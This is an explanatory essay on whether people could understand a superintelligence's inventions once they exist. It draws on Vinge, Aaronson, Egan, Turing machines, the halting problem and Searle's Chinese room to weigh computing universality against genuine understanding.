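# Whether humans could understand a superintelligence's inventions after the fact

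## What would count as understanding an invention after the fact?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, a definition close to Nick Bostrom's in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Such a mind might produce machines, medicines or proofs that no person would ever have thought of. An invention is comprehensible after the fact if people can understand it once it exists and somebody explains it, even though no person could have invented or predicted it. Writers disagree about how much of a superintelligence's work people could understand in this way. Some hold that people can come to understand anything that has an explanation, while others expect us to understand such work about as little as a goldfish understands the living room outside its bowl.

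Here the invention already exists and works, and its maker, or people who have studied it, are trying to explain it to everyone else. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) described a version of this in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in *Nature* written as an editorial. In the story, "metahumans", whose abilities come from a gene therapy that doctors must give before an embryo's brain starts to form, have taken over scientific research. They share their findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive. The journals print translations into human language, but even the most brilliant human readers find these puzzling. No human has submitted original research for publication in 25 years.

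The human scientists who stay in the field have become interpreters. Some decipher metahuman publications, and experiments have confirmed one interpretation of ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Others take metahuman appliances apart and learn something about how to assemble materials molecule by molecule. A third group observes a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a portable neutrino detector that is also a metahuman product. No human knows how the detector works.

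Do these people understand metahuman science? They can operate the detector, they can confirm a translation by experiment, and they have worked out parts of some appliances. A plain yes or no would hide the differences between these achievements. (They also work without much help. Chiang's metahumans do not go out of their way to teach, and a maker who wanted to explain might get people a good deal further.)

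### Five grades of understanding

A refrigerator shows the differences, since most people own one but few could build one. *Using* one takes very little understanding. A person sets the dial and puts the milk in, and the milk stays cold. Chiang's collider-watchers have this grade of understanding of their detector.

*Checking* that a refrigerator works takes a thermometer, an electricity meter and perhaps a month of hot weather, and the checker doesn't need to understand the mechanism. But checking covers only what somebody thought to test. For decades, refrigerators that ran on chlorofluorocarbons passed any test a household was likely to run, while the gas that leaked from them destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere. Measuring how well they cooled food could not have revealed this danger. Chemists discovered it in the 1970s by working out what happens to the molecule at that altitude.

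*Following* an invention means going through its mechanism step by step. In a refrigerator, a compressor squeezes a vapour, which makes it hot. The hot vapour runs through coils on the outside of the cabinet, gives up heat to the room and turns to liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow tube into a region of low pressure, where it becomes very cold. It then runs through coils inside the cabinet, where it absorbs heat from the food, boils, and returns to the compressor as vapour. Someone who follows the refrigerator can say what happens at each step and confirm that it does.

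*Grasping* why a refrigerator works is a further step. A liquid absorbs heat when it boils and releases heat when it condenses, and its boiling point rises with pressure. The compressor and the narrow tube keep the fluid at two pressures, low enough inside the refrigerator that it boils at, say, −20 °C, and high enough outside that it condenses at, say, 40 °C. Heat flows from the food into the colder fluid, and from the hotter fluid into the room. A person who has grasped this can answer questions that nobody has taken them through. For example, they can work out that leaving the door open would warm the kitchen, because the outer coils give off all the heat taken from the inside plus the energy the motor uses. With a little thermodynamics, they can also work out that no refrigerator of any design can move more than about 17 joules of heat for each joule of work when holding 4 °C in a room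 at 20 °C.

*Extending* an invention means being able to change it or build on it. An engineer at this grade can choose a different fluid and work out the new pressures, or run the cycle to draw heat from cold outdoor air and warm a house, as a heat pump does. Chiang's editorial writer hopes for something like this when he suggests that humans may notice uses for metahuman research that metahumans have overlooked.

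People usually reach these grades in order, but they can skip some. A repairer may follow every step of the cycle without ever asking why the pressure matters, and a physics student may grasp the principle but be unable to trace it in the actual tubes. With a large invention, people often grasp the main idea and follow only a few of the details, and a group may together understand what no single member does. So whether people could understand a superintelligence's inventions depends on which grade is meant, and on whether "people" means one person or many.

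### What kind of mind made it

The way in which an invention is hard to understand depends partly on the kind of mind that made it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster than us at the work we can do. Its advantage over us is likened to that of humans over other animals, or of people with a certain mental capacity over people who lack it.

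A person could have taken each step a speed superintelligence takes in making an invention, but there may be a great many steps. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers, which would fit about 2,700 years of thought into one of their days. With a collective superintelligence, someone might easily follow each part of the work, though no one could understand the whole. Only a quality superintelligence might have a single idea, however short, that was beyond us. Vinge also distinguished speed from quality, calling mere speed "weak superhumanity" and reserving "strong superhumanity" for something deeper. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight, and clearly thought it would not.

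The three forms classify minds more neatly than they classify inventions. Bostrom separates what each form can do directly from what it can do indirectly, and on his account all three can do the same things indirectly, because each could eventually build the others. A fast but otherwise human-like mind could spend its 2,700 years designing a better kind of mind, which would then do the inventing. An invention that no human would have produced could also come from something other than a superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad ability from excellent performance on one type of task. A program that is far better than us at a single game, and useless at everything else, can still produce moves that people then have to make sense of.

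### Three questions

Discussions of superintelligence often treat three questions as one: whether people could predict an invention before it exists, whether they could understand it once it exists, and whether they could understand the mind that made it. An answer to one can then be mistaken for an answer to all three.

Nobody can predict an invention in full detail, almost by definition, because anyone who could write down the complete design in advance would already have invented it. This applies to human inventions too. Nobody in 1500 could have forecast the refrigerator, yet a patient teacher could have explained almost everything in the account above to a curious person of that time.

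Understanding an invention is also separate from understanding its maker. People can understand a refrigerator without knowing what Jacob Perkins was thinking when he patented a machine of this type in the 1830s. Physiologists know a great deal about how hearts work, though natural selection produced the heart without a mind. In Chiang's story, parents who let a metahuman child join metahuman culture watch the child "grow incomprehensible to them", while interpreters elsewhere in the same society make progress with metahuman papers. The reverse could also happen. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge imagined a superhuman creature much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. The part of it that made decisions might seem no deeper than a human being, while it correlated vast amounts of information below its awareness. Such a creature might be easy enough to talk to and still produce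 designs that neither it nor the people it talked to could explain.

Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, is the best-known statement of the view that superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. He predicted that technology would create such intelligence within thirty years, and called this event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". As part of his evidence, he cited his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out concretely what technology may do for us. They could once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but he wrote that they now "felt an opaque wall across the future", because even their most careful extrapolations soon led to the unknowable.

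If a novelist cannot extrapolate past a certain date, that shows a limit on forecasting. The same novelist, living after that date and able to examine the new machines, might follow a good explanation of them without trouble.

Vinge went further in interviews, telling Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he gave a comparison he liked to use. If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the 21st century, someone could explain our world to him and he would be up to speed in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Twain could not have predicted our world but could understand it afterwards. With the goldfish, Vinge moved from prediction to explanation, claiming that we would be in the fish's position next to a superintelligence.

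That is a much stronger claim, and it rests mostly on the comparison with a goldfish. The comparison is doubtful because nobody can explain anything to a goldfish, while human beings already explain things to each other. It takes a further argument to show that some things are beyond any explanation they could follow. One candidate is cognitive closure, the idea that a mind's make-up may prevent it from ever forming certain concepts. The economist Robin Hanson objected, in Vinge's summary, that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he was ready to defend a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". That claim would fit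 a world in which people used and checked nearly everything, followed some of it, and grasped the main ideas of a few things.

Vinge also made an exception for people who enhance their own minds as the machines improve. A friend in robotics had told him that nothing would be unintelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and Vinge in effect agreed. The open question is whether people with the brains they have now could understand the inventions with the help of teachers, paper and computers.

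### In principle and in practice

How much people could understand depends on how much time they have. People could understand something *in principle* if they could do so with unlimited time, patience and notes, and *in practice* if they could do so within human lifetimes and with existing resources. Suppose the full explanation of a device ran to a billion pages, each of them clear. A person who read a page a minute for eight hours every day would finish in about 5,700 years, so a person could understand the device in principle but not in practice. A thousand readers could divide the pages and finish in under six years, but each would have read only a thousandth of the explanation.

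The boldest claims about what humans could understand in principle rest on a fact about computers. A program is a list of instructions, each simple enough to carry out without insight. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a minimal machine for following such instructions, now called a Turing machine. It has a long tape divided into squares, each blank or holding a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. A fixed table of rules specifies, for each combination of symbol and internal state, what to write on the square, which way to move, and which state to enter next.

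A machine can add one to a number in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, by following a short table of rules. It starts at the right-hand digit. If the digit is 1, the machine writes 0, moves one square left and applies the same rules again. If the square holds a 0 or is blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, and stops at 1100, which is twelve. A person could carry out these rules correctly without learning that the marks stood for numbers.

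That machine can do only one job, but Turing showed that a single machine can do the jobs of all the others. Its user writes another machine's rule table on the tape as data, with that machine's input beside it, and the universal machine imitates the other by looking up its rules one by one. This universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is one, apart from the limit on its memory. So a cheap computer differs from an expensive one in speed and storage, but it could run all the same programs if it had enough time and memory.

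A person can apply a rule table with a pencil, so given enough paper, a person could in principle carry out by hand any program that a superintelligent computer runs. The argument from universality starts from this. In practice, someone doing one step every second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to repeat what a processor running a billion steps a second does in one second.

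## Why might nothing a superintelligence invents be beyond us?

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had "real trouble with" the idea that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs, and he used the universality of computers to argue against it. He was replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that by about 2045 people would upload their brains to computers and live forever. Aaronson thought this was compatible with the laws of physics but unlikely to happen soon.

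Aaronson argued that computing power has a ceiling. Turing machines can do a great deal that simpler machines cannot, but past a certain threshold "every machine can simulate every other one", though some are slower and others faster. He was answering the plausible argument that, because we understand far more than dogs do, some other being might understand far more than we do, and so on without limit. If minds have a similar threshold, and people are already past it, then a superintelligence could be much faster than us but could not belong to a higher kind. Vinge's dog would be below the threshold, and running its mind faster would not change that. We could still understand history after such minds arrived, but only "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

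In the same post Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away. AI has since advanced much faster than that. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), he described the first of his papers in which AI supplied a key step of the main proof. By September 2026 an OpenAI model, building on human work, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the Singularity "has already started". His argument about comprehension does not depend on the date, because the ceiling on computing power is the same whenever the machines arrive. In *Aaronson on Singularity*, a reply to the 2008 post, Robin Hanson agreed that AIs would be comprehensible but expected people to build them within about half a century by copying whole human brains into software.

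### A very large notebook

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan, a former programmer, made a version of this argument in an interview with Russell Blackford (2009). Blackford had asked about Freud's claim that science keeps humbling us. Copernicus removed us from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that we were animals, and Freud believed he had shown that we do not control our own minds. Egan thought this humbling had a limit. He said humans "have already crossed a threshold" that puts us on an equal footing with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

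Egan compared two computers he had owned, an Amiga 500 from 1988 and an iMac from 2008. He said the Amiga could do any calculation the iMac could if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, though it could not respond to outside events in real time. An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so he would have needed about 1,200 of them to match each gigabyte of the iMac's memory.

He suspected that something similar was true of "minds and the class of things they can understand". Aliens with a billion years of history might think faster than us and know more facts, but they would use the same basic general-purpose tools. Given enough patience and "a very large notebook", he believed, people could understand whatever the aliens had to say.

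Later in the interview, Egan drew on his experience of putting physics into novels. He said that plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics of Einstein's theory of gravity, and that specialists mostly perform fairly simple operations on ideas unfamiliar to everyone else. This is a good reason to think people could learn the rules of an alien mathematics, but a weaker reason to think they would see the point of it, since a student can learn to manipulate tensors and still have little idea why gravity is related to curved space.

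### How machines differ in power

The ceiling is easiest to understand if we start with a machine far below it. A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on. It reads a string of letters once, from left to right, and changes state at each letter according to a table. Its final state determines whether it accepts or rejects the string. Suppose we want it to accept only strings made of a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb.

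No finite automaton can do this. If an automaton with ten states reads eleven runs of a's separately, from a single a up to eleven, at least two runs must leave it in the same state, because there are more runs than states. Suppose these are the runs of four and seven. The machine's state is its only record of what it has read, so if four b's come next, it will either accept both strings or reject both. But it should accept four a's followed by four b's and reject seven a's followed by four b's, so it gets one of them wrong. An automaton with a million states fails in the same way on longer strings.

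Adding a *stack* to the machine lets it handle runs of any length. A stack works like a pile of plates that can grow to any height, but the machine can add or remove plates only at the top. It adds a plate for each a and removes one for each b, and it accepts if it removes the last plate on the last b.

A stack machine can't check that a third run is as long as the first two, as in aabbcc. Once it has matched the b's against the a's, the stack is empty and there is nothing left to compare the c's with. Using the stack differently doesn't help. Every long enough string that a stack machine accepts contains a short passage with one or two pieces that can be repeated together any number of times, and the machine will still accept the result. If the three runs are long, a short passage can't include letters from all of them. Repeating the pieces therefore lengthens one or two of the runs but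 not all three, so the machine accepts a string it should reject.

A Turing machine handles all three runs because it can go back over its tape and change what is there. It first checks that the letters are in the right order. Then it crosses out one a, one b and one c, returns to the left end and repeats. It accepts the string if every letter gets crossed out this way, and rejects it if one kind of letter runs out before the others. Adding a fourth run of d's would require a few more rules but not a new kind of machine.

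With a second stack, the stack machine could compute anything a Turing machine can. One stack can hold everything on the tape to the left of the head and the other everything to the right, so moving the head means moving a symbol from one stack to the other. Adding a third stack would not let the machine compute anything more.

The threshold is also surprisingly low. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) mentions universal Turing machines with fewer than two dozen rules, as well as Rule 110, which operates on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and every other cell stays as it is. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a laptop can.

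Since the 1930s people have proposed many other ways of computing by definite rules, and none has turned out to compute more than a Turing machine can. The *Church–Turing thesis* generalises from this experience. It holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following rules with unlimited time and paper. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the thesis leads some experts to regard the human level of intelligence as special, though people still debate whether the thesis can be proved. It has strong support as a claim about rule-following, but Aaronson's argument also requires a further claim about nature, that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine.

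### The price in time

Extra equipment can still make a machine much faster. Suppose a Turing machine has to check whether a string of 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's has the same number of each. A machine with two tapes can copy the a's onto the second tape and then run back along the copy as it reads the b's, which takes about 2,000 steps. A one-tape machine can reach the same correct answer by crossing out the letters in pairs, but it must travel about 1,000 squares and back for each pair, or about 2 million steps in all.

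A one-tape machine can imitate any machine with several tapes. It stores the contents of all the tapes side by side on its own tape, with a mark to show where each head is. To imitate one step, it sweeps along the tape to find the marks, looks up the rule, and sweeps back to make the changes. After t steps, the other machine's heads can have moved at most t cells, so each sweep covers roughly t cells, and imitating t steps takes about t² steps. A million steps become about a trillion, so at a billion steps a second, a job that took a thousandth of a second would take about 17 minutes.

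For some tasks this slowdown is unavoidable. In the 1960s computer scientists proved that to check whether a string reads the same backwards, a one-tape machine needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the string's length. But a one-tape machine is a particularly awkward design. Someone with Egan's notebook could number the pages and turn straight to the right one, and the slowdown is much smaller between machines that can do this.

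Quantum computers, which use the behaviour of matter at very small scales, are a harder case. An ordinary computer can compute everything a quantum computer can, so the ceiling covers both. But the obvious way to simulate a quantum computer requires a list of numbers that doubles in length with each additional quantum bit. For 300 quantum bits, the list would have about 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better methods exist for special cases, but nobody knows one that is fast in general. So if a superintelligence ran on a large quantum computer, a person might be able to imitate its thinking in principle but not in practice, even with all the paper that could exist.

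Aaronson's own, simpler example was a human who thought at 10,000 times our speed. Going through one second of that person's thought at an ordinary pace would take nearly three hours, and an hour of it would take over a year without sleep. A scholar who spent a forty-year career on the project would cover about a day and a half. One year of it would take 10,000 years, roughly the time since people began to farm, and by then the fast thinker would have produced another 100 million years' worth of thought.

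But people would have to replay every thought only in the worst case. Most inventors spend a good part of any year on ideas that don't work, and someone who wants to understand the finished invention can skip those. How much shorter the remaining explanation would be depends on the invention, and we can't work it out just from a factor of 10,000 in thinking speed.

### Above the ceiling

Some problems are beyond every Turing machine. The best known is the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program gives an answer only if it does stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can give the right answer in every case. Suppose there were such a program, called Judge. A programmer could then write another, called Contrary, that reads the text of any program and runs Judge to find out whether that program would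 stop when given its own text as input. If Judge outputs yes, Contrary runs forever, and if Judge outputs no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Judge predicts. Judge is wrong in that case, so no program can be right in every case.

Limits like this apply to AI as much as to us. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by its models, and Aaronson picked out one about polynomial equations on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. Some of these equations, such as x² + y² = 1, have many solutions in fractions, whereas others, such as x² + y² = 3, have none. The result is a proof that no program can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has such a solution, so the AI that found the proof cannot write such a program either.

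Mathematicians can still describe more powerful machines on paper. In 1939 Turing described a machine with an *oracle*, an unexplained device that tells it in a single step whether any ordinary program ever stops. Such a machine could find out whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes by asking the oracle whether a program that searches for an exception ever stops. But the argument about Judge and Contrary also applies to machines with oracles, so no machine with this oracle can decide which machines with the same oracle stop. That would take a stronger oracle, but machines with the stronger oracle would have their own halting problem, and so on without end.

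The *arithmetical hierarchy* classifies questions about whole numbers by how far up this ladder they lie, counting how often each question alternates between "there is" and "for every". The first oracle can answer a halting question, which asks only whether there is a step at which a program stops on a given input. A question with two such phrases asks whether, for every input, there is a step at which the program stops, and the first oracle cannot answer it in general. A question with three asks whether there is a number such that, for every input above it, there is a step at which the program stops, and even the second oracle cannot answer that in general.

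Mathematics can describe machines more powerful than Turing machines, and others more powerful than those, but Aaronson's ceiling applies to machines that somebody could build. Computing beyond that ceiling is called *hypercomputation*, and it would matter to the argument only if physics allowed it. One proposed machine would take one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter of a second for the one after that, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds, so it could solve the halting problem by running the program and seeing whether it stopped. But its moving parts would soon have to travel faster than light or shrink smaller than an atom. Other designs depend on measuring some quantity to infinitely many decimal places, and real measurements always contain some noise. Nobody has built a hypercomputer, and nothing in well-tested physics offers a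 practical way to build one. If a superintelligence found a way, it could give us answers that no person could work out, even with unlimited time and paper.

A few writers think the human brain is already such a device. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) concludes that either the brain uses processes that no Turing machine can compute, or human reasoning is inconsistent. Its author rejects the second possibility, though many readers will find it easier to accept than the first, given how often people contradict themselves. If the author is right, an AI on an ordinary computer could never fully match us. But the paper allows for AI that also goes beyond Turing machines, and nobody could say how far above us such an AI might be.

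### Are people above the threshold?

The argument also depends on people being universal machines, and there is a good historical reason to think they are. When Turing wrote his 1936 paper, a "computer" was a person who calculated with pencil and paper, and he designed his machine as a model of one. He limited it to a finite number of symbols because a person could not reliably tell infinitely many apart. Rule and Piantadosi also point out that many people learn programming languages that can express any program, and can reason about what the programs will do.

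Egan's notebook is essential because a brain has a vast but finite number of possible states. A person without notes is, strictly speaking, a very large finite automaton, so the argument about the pigeons applies. The notebook takes the place of a Turing machine's tape. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the same hierarchy of machines and reaches the opposite conclusion. He observes that simpler machines cannot do what more complex ones can, and that some researchers model human computation in practice as much more limited than a Turing machine. He and Egan could both be right, since Egan was assuming unlimited patience and paper.

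Anna Salamon raised a different difficulty in the comments on Aaronson's 2008 post. She suggested that people are universal in the sense that they can imitate a Turing machine with some training and a pen and paper, and that one could probably condition mice to do the same. The mice would need to learn a simple scheme such as Rule 110 and have a device to record the results. Engineered microbes might manage it too. If so, universality in this sense does not separate us from mice, and it is hard to see how it could make us equal to a superintelligence.

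Aaronson replied that the analogy between levels of intelligence and levels of computing power was "not all that strong", but might be stronger than Salamon allowed. He wasn't sure that anyone could teach a rat even to compute "exclusive or", which means answering yes when exactly one of two signals is present. Humans differ, he thought, because one can give them an arbitrary program to follow. This matters for explanation, because a person can take instructions about something entirely new, but it still only shows what people can carry out, not necessarily what they can understand. Salamon's mice, if they existed, would compute without any idea of what they were computing, and her objection applies to anyone who infers understanding from universality alone.

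Rule and Piantadosi make a stronger claim, that human minds can devise and analyse "effectively any computation" as well as execute it. Their evidence is that people reason successfully about programs. That is true of many programs, but people wrote most of these for their colleagues to read. It is much less certain that people could reason as well about every program, and because of the halting problem, neither people nor AIs can have a general method for predicting what a program will do.

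When Blackford posted Egan's remarks on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), one reader replied with an example from chess. Two programs of the time, Chessmaster and Rybka, ran on the same computers, but Rybka was rated about 400 points higher, which means it could expect to score about ten points in every eleven games against Chessmaster. The reader concluded that intelligence lies mainly in the program, not the machine running it. Egan could answer that a universal machine can always run the better program, and that a person with a notebook could too.

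### The argument in numbered steps

Written out in full, the argument from universality runs as follows.

1. Whatever a superintelligence does in making an invention, a Turing machine could also do, given enough time and tape.
2. A universal machine can do whatever any Turing machine can do.
3. A person with unlimited time, patience and paper can do whatever a universal machine can do.
4. So such a person could carry out every step of the superintelligence's work.
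5. Anyone who can carry out every step of a piece of work can come to understand it.
6. So people could, in principle, understand anything that a superintelligence invents.

Premise 2 is a theorem. Premise 1 would be false if physics allowed hypercomputers. Premise 3 ignores finite memories and short lives, which is acceptable in a claim about what is possible in principle. Premise 5 moves from "can compute" to "can understand". Turing's results don't support that step, because they concern only what a machine can compute, and Egan himself presented it as a suspicion. For example, a person who worked through the chess program Rybka by hand, one instruction at a time, would play superb chess, very slowly, and might never find out why any of the moves was good.

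## Is carrying out every step the same as understanding?

Athena Andreadis, commenting on *Interview with Greg Egan*, called Egan "formally correct" about computers but treated conscious minds as a separate question. Other critics also accept the computer science but accuse Egan of changing the meaning of "we". They argue that a person who carried out an alien's reasoning one mark at a time would not be the one who understood it.

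Carrying out every step is too weak a test of understanding. A reader who could never have come up with Egan's ideas, even with years to think, could in principle simulate his brain on paper, cell by cell, and copy out the novel that resulted. They could even do it without a brain to copy, by listing every possible program and running one step of the first, then another step of the first and one of the second, then a step of each of the first three, and so on. Every program would eventually get as many steps as it needed, so Egan's next novel would turn up somewhere in the output, among a vast amount of nonsense. If working through a program counted as having its ideas, anyone with enough paper could have invented whatever a superintelligence could. Nobody means that by "inventing", and it is just as odd a meaning for "understanding".

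### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. Some programs of the time could answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, and a program could give the same answer when asked. Some researchers said that such a program understood the story.

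Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes, copies out the symbols the rules specify, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Yet even when he answers that the man did not eat the hamburger, he does not know that the story mentions a hamburger.

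The rules in Searle's Chinese room connect Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, and the English only tells Searle which shapes to look for and which to copy. The room therefore doesn't need a translator, although the Language Log blog post *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* objects that Searle leaves out the step of translating between Chinese and English. A translation might teach him that the story is about hamburgers, but without one he can do the job perfectly for years and never find out.

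Krycho's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises Searle's conclusion as "formal operations on symbols cannot produce thought". If that is right, a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program. Philosophers have disputed this since Searle proposed it. The objection to Egan needs only the weaker claim that Searle, the man in the room, doesn't understand Chinese, which hardly anyone disputes.

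The most popular answer to Searle is the *systems reply*. It grants that the man doesn't understand the story, but holds that he is only one part of a larger system that does understand Chinese. The system also includes the rule book, the symbols and the notes he makes as he works. Similarly, a person can understand Chinese even though no single cell in their brain does.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that his brain would then be running two minds, one that speaks English and one that speaks Chinese, and that the English speaker would know no more about the other's thoughts than before. That may sound far-fetched, but a man who could memorise such a rule book would already be very unlike an ordinary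 person.

The systems reply may well succeed against Searle, but it doesn't help Egan, because it attributes the understanding to the person and the notebook together and none to the person alone. If someone works through a superintelligence's program by hand and the system comes to understand a new kind of engine, humans would understand the engine only in the sense that a human would be part of something that did. The technicians who keep a data centre cool are also part of a system, and no one thinks they therefore understand what its computers work out.

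The person's share of the work is also very small. At each step they look up one rule and make one mark, and a clockwork device could replace them without changing what is written in the notebook. A brain could retain only a tiny fraction of the notebook's contents, so after a million years the person would have forgotten nearly everything they had written. Some of Egan's critics make a similar point about enhancement. They argue that a human whose brain had grown to the size of Jupiter might follow a superintelligence's arguments, but could hardly be called human.

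The operator has one advantage over Searle. A superintelligence would presumably know English, so the operator could write a question on the tape, work through the program for a very long time, and read an answer in plain words. The answer might teach them a great deal, but they would be learning from the explanation rather than from carrying out the steps. Anyone could learn the same thing much sooner by asking a superintelligence running on its own computer.

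### A chimpanzee with a rule table

Later arguments about Egan include a more pointed version of Salamon's example of mice trained to compute without knowing what they computed. Suppose trainers could teach a chimpanzee or a dog to carry out the rules of a universal machine. With unlimited time and paper, the animal could then simulate a human brain. We know what the simulated brain would understand because we have such brains ourselves.

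Suppose a chimpanzee is trained to simulate, on paper, the brain of a mathematician who has just seen why a theorem is true. Estimates of the computing needed to simulate a brain vary enormously, but a middling one is 10¹⁵ simple operations for each second of thought. At one operation a second, the chimpanzee would need over 30 million years to reproduce that second. The paper would then contain a record of the insight, but the chimpanzee would know no more about the theorem than when it started.

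A chimpanzee like this would be universal in the computer scientist's sense, but what it grasped would still differ greatly in kind from what the mathematician grasped. So universality alone can't rule out a similar difference between us and a superintelligence, though it gives no reason to believe in one either.

Some of Egan's defenders think it is empty to say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to dogs. They ask what would be to dogs as dogs are to us. Fish might be the answer, but it would be strange to say that fish find dogs incomprehensible, since fish don't try to comprehend anything. On this view there is a single gap, between creatures that deal in explanations and creatures that don't, and anyone who treats it as one of many is assuming that the others exist.

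This complaint about the ladder is fair, and it weakens Vinge's comparison with the goldfish. But the objection to Egan still holds, because the same thing can happen with people. Some people could learn to apply a universal machine's rules accurately, but no teacher has managed to teach them linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. These people understand plenty of other things, so the idea of comprehension does apply to them. Perhaps they would succeed with better teaching or a longer attention span. But learning the machine's rules would not teach them linear algebra, even though the machine can do any calculation in the subject.

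### Shared tools of reasoning

Egan can reply that he was claiming other beings think with the same general-purpose tools as we do, not recommending blind copying. He presumably meant the tools of abstract reasoning, such as naming a pattern, defining a new idea in terms of older ones, working out what follows, and checking the result. If aliens use these too, then a person who reads their science can reason through the steps as well as copy them. Each step would be a thought that a human could have, though there would be a great many of them.

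This is a better argument, and it has some historical support. People have repeatedly extended what they can think about by inventing notations and rules for using them, and sometimes the rules came long before the understanding. In 1572 the Italian mathematician Rafael Bombelli was working on the equation x³ = 15x + 4. The standard formula gave an answer containing the square root of −121, but no number he knew of gives a negative result when squared. Bombelli made up rules for adding and multiplying such expressions anyway. The impossible parts cancelled, leaving x = 4, which is correct, since 64 = 60 + 4.

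He could carry out every step but not say what the new quantities were. In 1797 the surveyor Caspar Wessel gave a satisfying answer by treating them as points on a plane, where multiplying by the square root of −1 turns a point through a right angle about the origin. Students now learn this picture in an afternoon. So carrying out steps without understanding them can be a stage on the way to understanding. Someone who ran a superintelligence's program by hand could likewise stop to study it. Unlike a trained dog, they could change a part and watch what happened, or look for recurring patterns and name them.

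But Bombelli had a few rules, which he had devised himself, for manipulating something close to ordinary numbers. Someone simulating a mind cell by cell would have to carry out 10¹⁵ steps for each second of its thought, and no single step would contain an idea. They might find the ideas by studying the patterns in the steps, if a human could form those ideas. Egan's remark about shared tools assumes that a human could. This is a reasonable guess about minds, since any successful inventor probably has to abstract and deduce in some way, but Turing's theorem doesn't support it.

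### Notes that help and notes that replace

There is also a case for Egan's notebook, because ordinary notes extend what people can think. Albert Einstein is supposed to have said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. When a mathematician needs forty pages of working, we still credit them with understanding the problem.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be literally part of someone's mind. They described Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before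 he looked, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They reasoned that the notebook does for him what memory does for her, and that it shouldn't matter whether the information is inside the skull.

This could help Egan if the notebook were part of the person's mind, because the person would then understand whatever the two understand together. But Clark and Chalmers did not count every notebook as part of its owner's mind. They counted Otto's because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and trusts what he reads there. They also suggested, less confidently, that he must have consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past. Someone simulating a superintelligence could not easily find anything in their notebook, which might fill a galaxy. They have also never accepted any entry about the engine, because they can't tell that it is about an engine.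 They wrote every mark themselves, but without knowing what it meant, as Searle did when he wrote about the hamburger.

Two pupils can write out the same long multiplication correctly and understand it differently. To multiply 47 by 36, each pupil first works out 47 × 6 = 282. On the next line, each writes a 0, then puts 47 × 3 = 141 in front of it to make 1,410. Adding the two lines gives 1,692. One pupil writes the 0 because the teacher said to, while the other writes it because the 3 in 36 stands for thirty.

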